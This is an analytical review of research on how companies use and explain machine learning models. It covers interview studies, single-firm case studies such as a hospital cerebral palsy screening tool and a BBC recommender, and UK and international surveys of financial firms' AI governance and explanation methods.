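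Organisation F worked on risk models for car insurance. It wanted to tell drivers how it priced people like them, by showing which past drivers in the training data had most affected their own predictions. For this it used *influence functions*, which estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. The estimate avoids retraining the model for every example. For a past driver $z$ and a current driver $x$, it is

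$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

- $L(x)$ and $L(z)$ are the model's errors on the two drivers.
- $\nabla_\theta L$ describes how quickly an error changes as each of the model's parameters $\theta$ changes.
- $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the average training error curves as the parameters change.

$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so the calculation was too slow for a customer waiting for an answer. More seriously, when the firm let it finish, many of the most influential drivers were outliers who were influential for everybody despite resembling nobody. A likely reason is that the model tends to fit unusual drivers badly, which makes $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ large in the formula and raises their influence whichever driver $x$ is asking.

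The influence calculation may have been faithful to the model, but the insurer wanted similar drivers, and influential examples are not necessarily similar ones. A simple search for past drivers with similar records would have come closer to its goal. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential examples, but only one had deployed them.

### Trust between colleagues

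Explanations can affect whom people trust inside a company even if customers never see them. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare, social media and manufacturing. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The interviews covered when and why participants needed to make models understandable, how they did it, and who else took part.

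They distinguished three roles. *Builders* design and test the model. *Breakers*, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for problems in it and need not know much about machine learning. *Consumers* use the output and often work for the same company. One person can have more than one role.

Much of the explaining happened in conversations between builders and breakers, which could start before a model existed. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors wrote a document together explaining what each input meant and why using it would be legal. Such a document explains the choices people made without approximating them with SHAP or LIME. A data engineer at a bank said that designing the inputs with the compliance team made it easier to win the team's trust later.

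Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP and felt uneasy about them. A data scientist in finance found LIME "highly volatile, depending on the seed", the number that starts its random sampling. The same person got consistent results from SHAP but would not say it was good enough.

Nearly all the interviewees said they needed to trust their own models, but many said that persuading others often came first. The same data scientist had spent years winning over internal oversight groups, including legal, compliance and fair-lending staff, by giving them plots and information to pass on to their superiors. In return, the team got more freedom to choose models and looser monitoring requirements.

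Relaxing their monitoring was a substantial concession for the auditors to make in response to an explanation. They had some reason to do so if they had used the plots to look for faults and found none. If they had mainly grown comfortable with the team, they gave up a safeguard because they felt reassured. The interviews don't show which happened, because Hong and colleagues heard about the auditors' trust from the person who had wanted it.

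A few interviewees suggested that colleagues and users were comforted just by having an explanation, because it was a sign of "due diligence". A bad model can come with an explanation too, so this trust has the same weakness as the trust produced by the empty sentences in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app. A user experience researcher warned that when enough people in a company say an AI system can be trusted, others build on it without checking.

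One head of machine learning gave users a guarantee instead. Her team could restrict a model during training so that, for example, a higher grade average or admission test score never counted against an applicant. The guarantee covers only one aspect of the model's behaviour, but it holds for every applicant, which no collection of Shapley values can ensure.

Explanations also had commercial uses. Bank representatives had to justify refusals to customers, and they also wanted to grant more loans. The finance data scientist said that sales staff were often more curious than the customer about why the bank had refused a loan. An explanation that helps staff turn a refusal into an approval may be good for the applicant, but it also lets them change an application until the model accepts it, even if the borrower is no more likely to repay.

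### Selling explanations and reaching end users

Companies that sell AI have a further reason to explain it. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues, who all worked at Siemens, interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. They spoke to managers, sales staff and safety engineers as well as data scientists, and asked about every stage from collecting data to maintaining a finished system. Interviewees said that customers had come to know more about AI and expect more from it, so explainability could set a product apart from its competitors by promising greater trust and acceptance. They also said that customers' trust depends partly on a supplier's brand, business habits and existing relationships, and that customers can be suspicious of even a trusted brand when it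 sells AI.

Data scientists used LIME and heat maps to trace errors and to discuss models with domain experts. These tools helped them check whether a model had learned meaningful relationships, but often didn't help them judge whether it was ready to deploy, which also depends on how it performs on unfamiliar data and as conditions change. Some data scientists doubted that the methods could handle complex models at all and relied on performance tests.

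Many data scientists also disliked taking responsibility for systems they struggled to test, and interviewees repeatedly suggested that XAI could relieve part of this burden. It can do so by revealing weak points that developers then fix, but if it only makes them feel less exposed, the risk to customers stays the same.

One of the study's eleven initial hypotheses was that XAI relieves data scientists' lack of trust in their own models. The paper's final verdicts cover only the other ten. The paper gives the number of data scientists as 19 in the text and 11 in a table, and it contains no direct quotations because the researchers had promised anonymity. Readers therefore cannot tell how many people held a particular view or how they worded it.

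Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, looked more closely at how practitioners explain models to people outside the technical team. They interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, and asked how they defined explainability, what they did to provide it, and what made it difficult. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME with technical and legal colleagues. Practitioners had no standard method for end users and improvised with plots, simple rules, dashboards and meetings. Ten of the 14 said it was hard to communicate with non-technical people, and seven complained that there were no standard approaches.

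Five interviewees named the "trust gap" as a challenge. Those the paper cites on this point talked about addressing people's concerns and convincing them that the results were reliable. In their reported comments, none of them considered whether a doubtful user might be right. A team that sees distrust only as a communication problem will look for a more persuasive explanation and may not check the model, even though the distrust could be evidence of a fault.

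Habiba and colleagues also asked what practitioners gave up for explainability. Nine mentioned security or privacy. One described a system for detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, where fully explaining why a claim looked suspicious would teach fraudsters to avoid detection. Seven said that explainability reduces accuracy, including one who said "better explainability leads to poor results". Rudin disputes this for tables of meaningful data such as loan records. The interviews cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody built both a simple model and a complex one and compared them, but they suggest that companies might never try the simpler model because they expect it to be less accurate.

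Practitioners who explain language models have similar complaints. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from industry and five from universities between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven of the 15 were not very satisfied with the methods they had. The interviewees wanted explanations that were faithful and simple, and found it hard to judge an explanation's quality. Faithfulness and simplicity can conflict, because a short account of a large language model has to leave out most of its computation.

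### Finding errors and the second black box

The interviewees with the most specialised knowledge were among the most sceptical about trust. From January to March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about both XAI and the certification of AI systems. They asked which methods the experts used, what they hoped to achieve, whether the methods helped, and how the experts checked this. They also asked whether anyone could measure explainability well enough to certify it.

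All 15 interviewees considered explainability important, as one would expect from people who work on it. But they said most development processes still did not include it, partly because companies did not think it was worth the cost. This was a particular problem when an outside client paid for the project. Those who did use explanations wanted to find errors, satisfy regulators or customers, improve a project's public image, or help departments such as compliance understand a model.

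Because the experts had such different goals, they had no common standard for comparing methods, and practitioners tended to pick whatever was easy to implement, often SHAP. A method that is good at finding errors may be poor at improving a project's image, and vice versa, so a team that has not settled on a goal can hardly tell whether it has picked the wrong method.

Their successes were mostly discoveries about a model or its data. In one project, explanations exposed errors in an image-processing system, and in another they revealed bias in a text-processing system. A third project found new groupings in the data that domain experts considered sensible. One expert used SHAP to communicate within the company, but only with people experienced enough to read it.

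The failures were more varied. Some explanations were too complex for their audience. In other cases, the experts who were supposed to study the explanations had no time. One interviewee gave up on counterfactuals because too many of the inputs were sensitive or impossible for a person to change. Two had trouble with time series, such as sensor readings, where a pattern may lie in how often a signal repeats. A method that scores each moment separately can miss that pattern. Sometimes nobody knew enough about the process behind the data to judge whether a correlation made sense.

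Many of the experts criticized the idea that XAI creates trust among end users. They argued that it replaces one untrustworthy black box, the model, with "another black-box", the explanation method. A loan officer who cannot check a neural network usually cannot check SHAP either, and would learn little from hearing that another method gives a different answer. Fresz and colleagues add that the model is opaque because it is too complex for anyone to follow, whereas SHAP is a published procedure that a person could learn. One interviewee therefore suggested training users in both AI and XAI.

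Training would help with only part of the problem. An officer who understands SHAP knows what the scores mean and what they leave out, but still needs a way to tell whether this particular model deserves trust. The objection is also less serious for engineers, who can test a suspicious explanation by changing the model. How widely the experts shared the objection is unclear, because the paper gives no number beyond "many" and its table of individual opinions does not cover end users' trust.

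In that table, 13 of the 15 judged that XAI in general was not yet where it should be. Only one called its current state good, citing the theoretical guarantees of some methods. Eight expected XAI to have a medium influence on certification, six expected less and one expected more. Those who had used XAI successfully were more inclined to include it in certification, usually as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and human inspection. Nearly all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without studying users.

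Two experts warned that explanations could mislead certifiers, who currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the relevant standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation can be wrong, so a manufacturer could unknowingly submit false evidence. To catch such errors, certifiers would have to examine how the manufacturer produced the explanation, which requires expertise that many of them lack.

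An expert with a background in neuroscience compared XAI to the way people often decide intuitively and invent a justification afterwards. In this expert's view, XAI may also produce a plausible justification when the only real explanation is the entire calculation. Fresz and colleagues reply that a good summary of the calculation could still be correct. Three other experts thought that researchers overestimate how much people want explanations. A busy doctor, for example, wants one only in certain cases and has little time to study it.

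### From improvised to formal work

Companies seem to organise their work on explanations better than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover responsible AI in general, with explanation as one topic alongside others such as fairness, privacy and safety. In studies from before 2022, practitioners often improvised explanations without guidance or support from their employers. Studies since 2023 more often describe explicit goals for explainability, internal audits, and staff whose job includes designing explanations, especially in finance and healthcare.

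The tools have also spread. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of the toolkits researchers showed them. In later studies, practitioners adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight the inputs that matter most to a particular audience. This makes explanations easier to read, but it also lets someone at the company decide what to leave out.

The trend is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect, because the earlier and later studies usually interviewed different people at different companies. Researchers can now recruit staff who specialise in responsible AI, and companies that employ such specialists are probably better organised than the rest, so the later studies may overstate the change. A study by Vaast, included by Deng and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed a general shift towards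 treating AI ethics as important, though this is a change in attitudes and not specifically in how companies explain their models.

Deng and colleagues also cite Habiba and colleagues' work with German practitioners as evidence of formal requirements and practices. The interviews described above only partly support this. Practitioners named legal duties and internal standards as reasons to explain a model, but half complained that they had no standard way to do it, and Habiba and colleagues conclude that industry lacks a standardised framework. A company may therefore be formally required to explain its models and still improvise the explanations.

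More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people responsible for this kind of work often lacked expertise or training. Some misused the tools or misread the results.

### Whom the interviews reached

Researchers who study companies rely heavily on interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used them, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three observed people at work and asked them about it as they went along, and only two included controlled experiments. The six interview studies of explanation found most of their participants through personal contacts or among organisations already interested in the subject:

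| Study | Date | People | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Published 2020 | About 50 | Mostly members of the Partnership on AI, plus technology and finance firms |
| Hong and colleagues | Published 2020 | 22 | Industry acquaintances and people they recommended |
| Decker and colleagues | Published 2023 | 36 | Siemens, start-ups, associations and research institutes |
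| Habiba and colleagues | Published 2024 | 14 | Personal contacts, LinkedIn and recommendations |
| Fresz and colleagues | January–March 2024 | 15 | The researchers' own networks |
| Dhaini and colleagues | December 2023–September 2024 | 15 | Contacts, recommendations and online searches |

Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 experts, of whom 14 were interested in taking part, and found one more by referral. People who agree to spend an hour discussing explanations probably care about them more than their colleagues do. Companies that tried explanations and gave up, or never saw the need, are less likely to be included. The widespread dissatisfaction is more striking because it comes from people who had reason to value the methods. However, "ten of 14" describes only those 14 people and can't be used to estimate a share of the industry.

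Most participants work in Western countries. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants (about 80% and 38%), but count only nine studies with participants from Asia. This imbalance could affect the findings. One study in their review found Chinese practitioners more optimistic than American ones about the social effects of large-scale data analysis, and several others found that technically trained staff in Asia played down the importance of responsible AI. Practitioners who worry less about these effects may have different or fewer reasons to explain a model.

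The systems discussed in these interviews are also older than the ones many companies now use. Most of them score, classify or forecast. There is much less evidence on groups of language models that work together as agents. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), for example, is based on 13 people at one organisation. Interviews on newer questions also tend to cover only one industry, as in the twenty interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026).

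None of the six studies set out to interview the applicants, drivers or patients whom the models affect. Their evidence about these people's trust comes from the practitioners who hoped to win it, and practitioners may not know when an explanation has misled a user, or even themselves. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. If interviewed, those data scientists could sincerely have said that the charts had helped.

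## Studies inside single firms and sectors

What people want from an explanation depends on their work. Chip engineers want help finding a fault, news editors want to catch embarrassing recommendations, and banks want something they can show a regulator. The seven studies below each cover one firm, one industry or one type of AI. Most rely on interviews, so they record what people said they wanted. A researcher watched people use an explanation in their work in only one study, at a Norwegian hospital.

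### Chip engineers who want a track record

Chip factories measure properties such as film thickness after a processing step. *Virtual metrology* replaces some of these measurements with a model's predictions from the machine's sensor data. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026), Mević and Krivić asked four engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon what they would need before trusting such a system, in interviews of about 15 minutes each. The engineers used almost no AI in their daily work, so they were describing needs they expected to have.

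Above all, the engineers wanted evidence that the system worked. One would first run it alongside the existing procedure and compare the results. Others wanted to see less scrap, or several years of correct predictions. Trust based on such a track record can be justified without explanation. But the engineers also said that repeated physical measurements sometimes disagree, so a mismatch with the existing procedure would not always mean the model was wrong.

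The engineers wanted explanations for other purposes, which depended on their role. The two process engineers, who keep production running, wanted to know what was wrong and where to look. A useful system for them would show which inputs it used and whether these were within their limits, and would detect when someone had serviced a machine or switched to a new product. The two development engineers, who design new processes, wanted a basic idea of how the algorithm worked, how confident it was in unusual cases, and what would happen if they changed a setting. This makes sense, because a track record on existing processes is weaker evidence about a new one. But with only two people in each role, the difference could also come from their personal preferences.

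None of the four interviewees asked for feature attribution scores, and Mević and Krivić conclude that methods such as SHAP do not match what practitioners need. This is plausible for the process engineers, since a SHAP score shows how much a sensor reading changed the prediction, not which part of the machine has failed. But people who hardly use AI may not ask for SHAP scores because they have never heard of them. All four also called explainability essential, but the interviewer had asked whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions, a question to which few engineers would answer no.

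### Requirements that nobody can test

Before a team builds an explanation, it has to decide what the explanation should achieve. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) studied this step at Daimler Truck. Requirements engineering (RE) is the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do. Eight practitioners wrote explanation requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver assistance feature that monitors the area beside a truck. They thought aloud while they collected, wrote up and checked the requirements, using three established techniques for each activity.

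The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. When brainstorming, they drifted towards performance and safety, which were more familiar and easier to measure. The requirements they wrote overlapped with others, such as fairness and transparency, and it was often impossible to tell whether a system met them. To take an invented example, "the driver shall understand why the truck braked" is much harder to test than "after a warning, nine in ten drivers can say where the cyclist was". When the participants checked their requirements, they often discussed the wording rather than whether the explanation would help anyone understand the system. Those who compared the requirements with regulations struggled with the legal terms and had no lawyer to ask.

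Habiba and colleagues think the problems build up from step to step rather than coming from any single technique, because a requirement that starts out vague is hard to write down precisely and then hard to check. The choice of participants may also have contributed, since all eight were engineers or researchers who had to guess what a driver would want to know. The results are preliminary. The researchers plan to develop a framework that guides teams through the whole process and to test it with the same practitioners.

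### Newsrooms that explain to editors first

News organisations use recommender systems to choose which articles or programmes to show. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *LA Times*. Seven of the nine personalised their recommendations. None reported using explainability algorithms, and most participants were more concerned about data and infrastructure. One team had only four data scientists. Engineers usually looked for faults by hand, for example by checking what the system recommended to a few users.

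The finding that nobody used explainability algorithms may be too strong. One participant described showing editors which features mattered most to the model, and thought the organisation's engineers "probably use everything" for feature attribution.

Three organisations had dashboards that helped engineers discuss the recommender with editors, but participants used them for different purposes. One participant used a dashboard to defend the system against editors' doubts, explaining why an article they had expected to do well had not attracted young readers. Another used one to let editors look for unsuitable recommendations. Editors there had objected when the system linked a report about arson attacks on a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day.

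Many participants were unsure whether readers wanted explanations. One said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because readers who don't know that an algorithm chose their articles have no reason to ask. Another participant said newsrooms worried about complaints and summed up their attitude as "don't poke the bear". Others were open to labels such as "because you read", and one organisation already displayed generic labels based on location.

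An earlier study looked at the BBC alone. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (2025), Cools interviewed 22 staff between September and December 2023 and held a workshop with six participants. The BBC had published principles that committed it to transparency, but each team understood them in terms of its own job:

- Editorial staff wanted recommendations to follow editorial standards. The recommender had once followed a serious documentary about eating disorders with a light-hearted programme about liposuction.
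- Data scientists wanted to understand and improve their algorithms, and recorded their choices in "decision logs" that other teams could check.
- Designers worked on labels for the audience, such as "Why you're seeing this".
- Legal staff wanted documentation that they could audit.
- Leadership was concerned with liability and the BBC's reputation, according to other staff. The list of interviewees names nobody from a leadership or strategy team.

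A team can satisfy one of these interpretations but not another. For example, a label might tell viewers that an algorithm chose the liposuction programme without helping an editor prevent similar mistakes. It was also unclear who was responsible for explanations overall, though one data manager suggested the Editorial Policy team.

Staff disagreed about the audience too. One called trust "our lifeblood", while a data scientist said that most people don't care about transparency statements and just want the content. Cools interviewed only staff, so we can't tell from the study who was right. Some interviewees thought that the BBC put more effort into explaining its systems to the public than to its own employees. Kareem and colleagues found the opposite emphasis in the nine organisations they studied. The BBC may differ because the public funds it through a licence fee, but the researchers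 also interviewed different kinds of staff, and the BBC interviews are older.

### Banks that need explanations people can follow

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, the researchers interviewed twenty people from banks, AI vendors, consultancies and similar firms, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance and explained their ranking. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion in the interviews and did not analyse them statistically.

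Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a system, and some ranked one of them low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt the system. The researchers call accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a trilemma, although participants expected all three rather than choosing among them. Cost and speed limited what was practical. One developer said that searching for counterfactuals was very expensive with a large model, and a project manager thought staff would go back to typing if a tool took an hour to answer.

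One developer's team, working in Asia, built a model that selected bank clients for credit card offers, partly from how often they logged in to the app and used cash machines. The business team could not follow the SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients, which give each input one fixed weight. The developer therefore sorted the inputs into three groups, for linear, inverse and complex effects. This was easier to read, but labelling an effect "complex" gives almost no information about what the input does. The bank's credit card base later grew by 40%, which is evidence that the model was commercially useful, but not that the business team understood it.

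Others used language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary sentences. One participant stressed that such text needs constant manual checking. The ranking task had no separate item for faithfulness, so it could not show how much participants cared about this problem.

The demand for explanations came largely from regulators. A manager at an AI vendor said explanations were "for the regulator mostly", while an executive at another vendor, in a market with weak regulation, was rarely asked how the model worked.

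### Industry and academia in text analysis

Explanations of text models highlight words, for example those that led a model to classify a post as hate speech. Dhaini and colleagues also compared their ten interviewees from industry with the five academics, although elsewhere in the paper they count nine and six. They conclude that both groups had similar motives, above all to justify a model's decisions. Their list of individual motives suggests a possible difference:

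| Motive | Industry (10 people) | Academia (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' trust, or their lack of it | 3 | 2 |
| Trust and acceptance among stakeholders | 0 | 1 |
| Debugging the model | 4 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but people who maintain working products may well think more about debugging. Some practitioners also wanted explanations to overcome resistance. A data scientist at a consultancy wanted to "reassure the clients", because doctors and patients could be afraid of a model that came without explanations. Such reassurance helps a consultancy sell its work even if the model isn't trustworthy.

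Both groups relied on the same methods. Eight people mentioned SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods. The paper reports that all 15 participants used SHAP, LIME or both, which fits these counts only if nobody used both. Explanations were a main requirement in the projects of seven participants and an optional extra for five, while the other three had not considered them. Most of the projects classified text. Participants found that their usual methods needed too much computing power to use on large language models.

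The paper doesn't break down the 11 dissatisfied participants by industry and academia, so it cannot show which group was less satisfied. The groups differed most clearly in how they defined explainability, with people in industry giving simpler and more consistent definitions than academics.

### Clinicians who wanted to check the video

The Infineon engineers had to imagine what they would want from an explanation, while clinicians at St. Olavs Hospital in Norway could not say what they wanted until they had used the system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is an 18-month study of a five-person development team there, whose software estimated the risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. Sporsem also spent 73 hours observing the clinicians. Three clinicians tested the software on nine infants, but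 saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

The project's researchers had already tried established explanation methods, but these hadn't satisfied the clinicians. When asked what they would need instead, the clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. The developers therefore showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The software predicted a 1% risk for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed, so they asked nothing. It also predicted 1% for the second, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

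The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant. One clinician replayed ten seconds of the video until her two colleagues saw the same signs. This gave the team the idea for a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk.

The graph was ready by the third infant. It showed an overall risk of 8%, with higher values near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that without other signs it was usually a coincidence. For the eighth infant, the software predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

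The developers had expected the clinicians to ask how the model worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its predictions with their own judgement. One developer concluded, "It is not XAI that has convinced our clinicians, it is just the output." The developers later realised that they themselves had wanted to know how the model worked, because they felt responsible for its predictions.

The graph is still a kind of explanation because it shows when the predicted risk was high, but it does not show why. The clinicians themselves came up with the clenched fist as the reason, and the model may have reacted to something else in those five seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians could come to believe the system reasons as they do and give its predictions too much weight. Clinicians might also assume they are at fault when it disagrees with them; the clinician's first thought about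 the eighth infant was "what did I miss?"

The team took her response to mean that the graph had helped the clinicians trust the system, but a careful clinician might recheck an alarming result whatever she thought of its source. Nobody measured trust, and the paper does not report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. The agreement in most other cases is not strong evidence either. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have the condition, so software that always predicted a low risk would probably have agreed with the clinicians most of the time.

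Two of the paper's authors were also among the people studied, and the hospital and university may profit if the system is sold. The other two authors collected and analysed the data to reduce the risk of bias.

### Who asked, who saw and who checked

| Setting | Who asked for explanations | Who saw them outside the development team | Did anyone check their effect on trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon (4 people) | Engineers, when an interviewer raised the subject | Nobody, as there was no system in daily use | No |
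| Daimler Truck (8) | The researchers, as an exercise | Nobody, as the participants only wrote requirements | No |
| News organisations (15) | Mainly engineers and editors | Editors at three organisations, and readers of at least one | No |
| BBC (22) | The BBC's own principles and its staff | Editorial and legal staff, and to some extent audiences | No |
| Finance (20) | Regulators and business teams | Business teams, auditors and regulators | No, only participants' impressions |
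| Text analysis (15) | Clients, users and the practitioners themselves | Clients and users in some projects | No, only practitioners' satisfaction |
| Hospital (3 clinicians, 5 developers) | Developers at first, then a clinician | The three clinicians | Only by observing their reactions |

These samples are too small and selective to show how common a view is, even within the same firm or industry. Another hospital's clinicians might ignore the graph, and other Infineon engineers might ask for SHAP scores. The studies are better evidence that a particular need or problem exists. They report almost nothing from the drivers, readers, bank customers and parents whom the systems affect.

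None of the studies tested whether trust depended on the quality of the model. The hospital could test this without new patients by showing clinicians old videos of infants whose diagnoses are now known, excluding any videos used to train the model. Some clinicians would see graphs from the real model and others would see graphs from a deliberately weakened one. If both groups followed the predictions equally often, the graphs would be creating trust that the model's quality did not justify.

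## Surveys of firms and practitioners

Surveys can show how common these needs and problems are if the right firms answer. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, have surveyed the industry's use of AI four times since 2019. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 26 October 2026) reports the latest results.

### Systems that firms buy

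According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 completed the full survey. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) focuses on AI from outside suppliers. A high-materiality system is one the firm itself rates as having a large impact, for instance on many customers or on its own solvency.

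| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

Some of these changes may come from the sample. The regulators warn that the survey's respondents and scope differed between editions, and *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a bulletin from the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the 2026 survey as voluntary. The percentages of systems also reflect large firms more than small ones, because ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems reported.

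Firms understand the AI they buy less well than the AI they build. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed themselves, only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party AI. For third-party AI, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

Such an assurance justifies trust only if it is evidence that the model works. Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a vendor who states that the model is accurate and agrees to pay compensation if it fails. The compensation limits the bank's losses but doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The vendor's statement is evidence of accuracy only if the vendor tested the model on applicants like the bank's and would have reported a bad result. If the vendor would have said the same about a worse model, the bank's trust is no better justified than trust in an empty explanation.

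Of the firms surveyed, 54% said they struggled to apply model risk management, the procedures for testing and documenting models, to models from vendors. This was the most common governance problem. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34% of firms, compared with 40% for security and resilience. The FCA reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after talking to about 140 firms. It said firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex (2026).

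DIGIT also reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Monitoring matters most for models bought from outside the bank, because it provides a track record that can justify trust in a system nobody at the bank can explain.

### Explanation tools without understanding

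Neither DIGIT nor Wraight gives a figure for explanation methods. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reports that 81% of firms using AI had at least one explanation method. Feature importance, which in this survey meant a general ranking of a model's inputs, was the most common (72%), followed by SHAP (64%). More than half the firms used three or more methods. Yet among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of their AI technologies, and 34% a "complete understanding".

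About 88 of the 118 respondents used AI, and about 71 of those had an explanation method. Only about 34 firms claimed to understand their AI completely, so at least 37 or so had a method but did not claim complete understanding.

The Bank of England attributes the lack of understanding largely to third-party models. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI systems in 2024, and nearly two-thirds of those in human resources and in risk and compliance. The 2026 difference between 24% and 77% is consistent with this explanation, although nearly a quarter of firms, some of which may not build any AI systems, did not report deep knowledge of their own.

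A bank can in principle run SHAP on a vendor's model without seeing inside it, because Kernel SHAP needs only inputs and outputs. But the vendor may charge for each of the thousands of queries this takes, or return only "accept" or "refuse". The scores would also cover only the inputs that the bank sends. For example, if the vendor used the applicant's postcode to look up local default rates in its own database, the scores would show that the postcode mattered, but not why. If the vendor then updated the database, the scores could change without anyone at the bank knowing the reason.

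The vendor could supply the SHAP scores, but the bank would then need to know which reference group the vendor had used. Even with an accurate explanation of every decision, the bank would still not know which borrowers the vendor trained the model on or whether the vendor tested it for discrimination.

The survey may also overstate how widespread the tools are, because it records whether a firm uses a method, not how much. Large British banks reported a median of 39 uses of AI, and a bank with that many counts the same whether it runs SHAP on one or all of them. A chart that a data scientist made once for a validation file also counts the same as one that loan officers read every day. In Bhatt and colleagues' 2020 study, interviewees reported no deployed global explanations, whereas 72% of the firms in 2024 used a general ranking of inputs. Practice may have changed, or the firms may have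 counted rankings that only their developers see.

"Understanding" is harder to interpret because the firms rated themselves. A firm that has studied its models closely may be less willing to claim complete understanding than a less careful firm. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to appear competent, so their admissions of partial understanding are more credible than their claims of complete understanding.

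The 2024 figures on methods may also be a poor guide to the AI that firms use now. Gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, was then the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, accounted for 17%. By 2026, generative AI, an overlapping but not identical category, made up 56% of reported systems. The practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found that their usual explanation methods needed too much computing power for large language models. A bank that keeps SHAP for its credit models could therefore truthfully report that it has an explanation method while having no explanations for most of its AI.

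These firms base their trust in their models on measured performance as well as explanations. In 2024, 88% of those using AI monitored accuracy or related measures, slightly more than had any explanation method.

### Regulators and bank executives worldwide

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026) covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among the regulators, 56% named opacity and lack of explainability as a top risk, fewer than named data privacy (80%) or unreliable outputs (70%).

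Financial firms outside Britain also rely on outside models. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms had built internal processes on external foundation models. Regulators, financial firms and vendors disagreed about who should be accountable for AI. Regulators most often placed the main responsibility on the financial institution (38%), but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. A bank that relies on its vendor's assurance may therefore expect to share the blame for a bad model, while its regulator expects the bank to have checked the model itself.

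The sample is large but includes only about four organisations per jurisdiction, so it can indicate which worries are common internationally but not what is typical of any one country.

In mid-2026, FT Longitude, a *Financial Times* research company, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries, with sponsorship from SAS and Microsoft. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% of them would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, and that 18% said their banks had fully operational governance processes for AI models.

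Saying that one would consider something is a weak commitment. An executive might accept an opaque system for sorting emails but reject one for refusing loans, and might want a large gain in accuracy in return for a small loss of transparency. The finding also presupposes that banks must give up transparency to get performance, which Rudin disputes for data such as loan records.

The survey's sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, both benefit from the message that banks want more powerful AI and lack the means to govern it. SAS sells analytics and AI governance software to banks, and Microsoft sells AI and cloud services. The executives may have answered honestly, but sponsors can still influence a survey by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Without the exact questions and the recruitment method, 63% is a poor estimate of what bank executives in general think.

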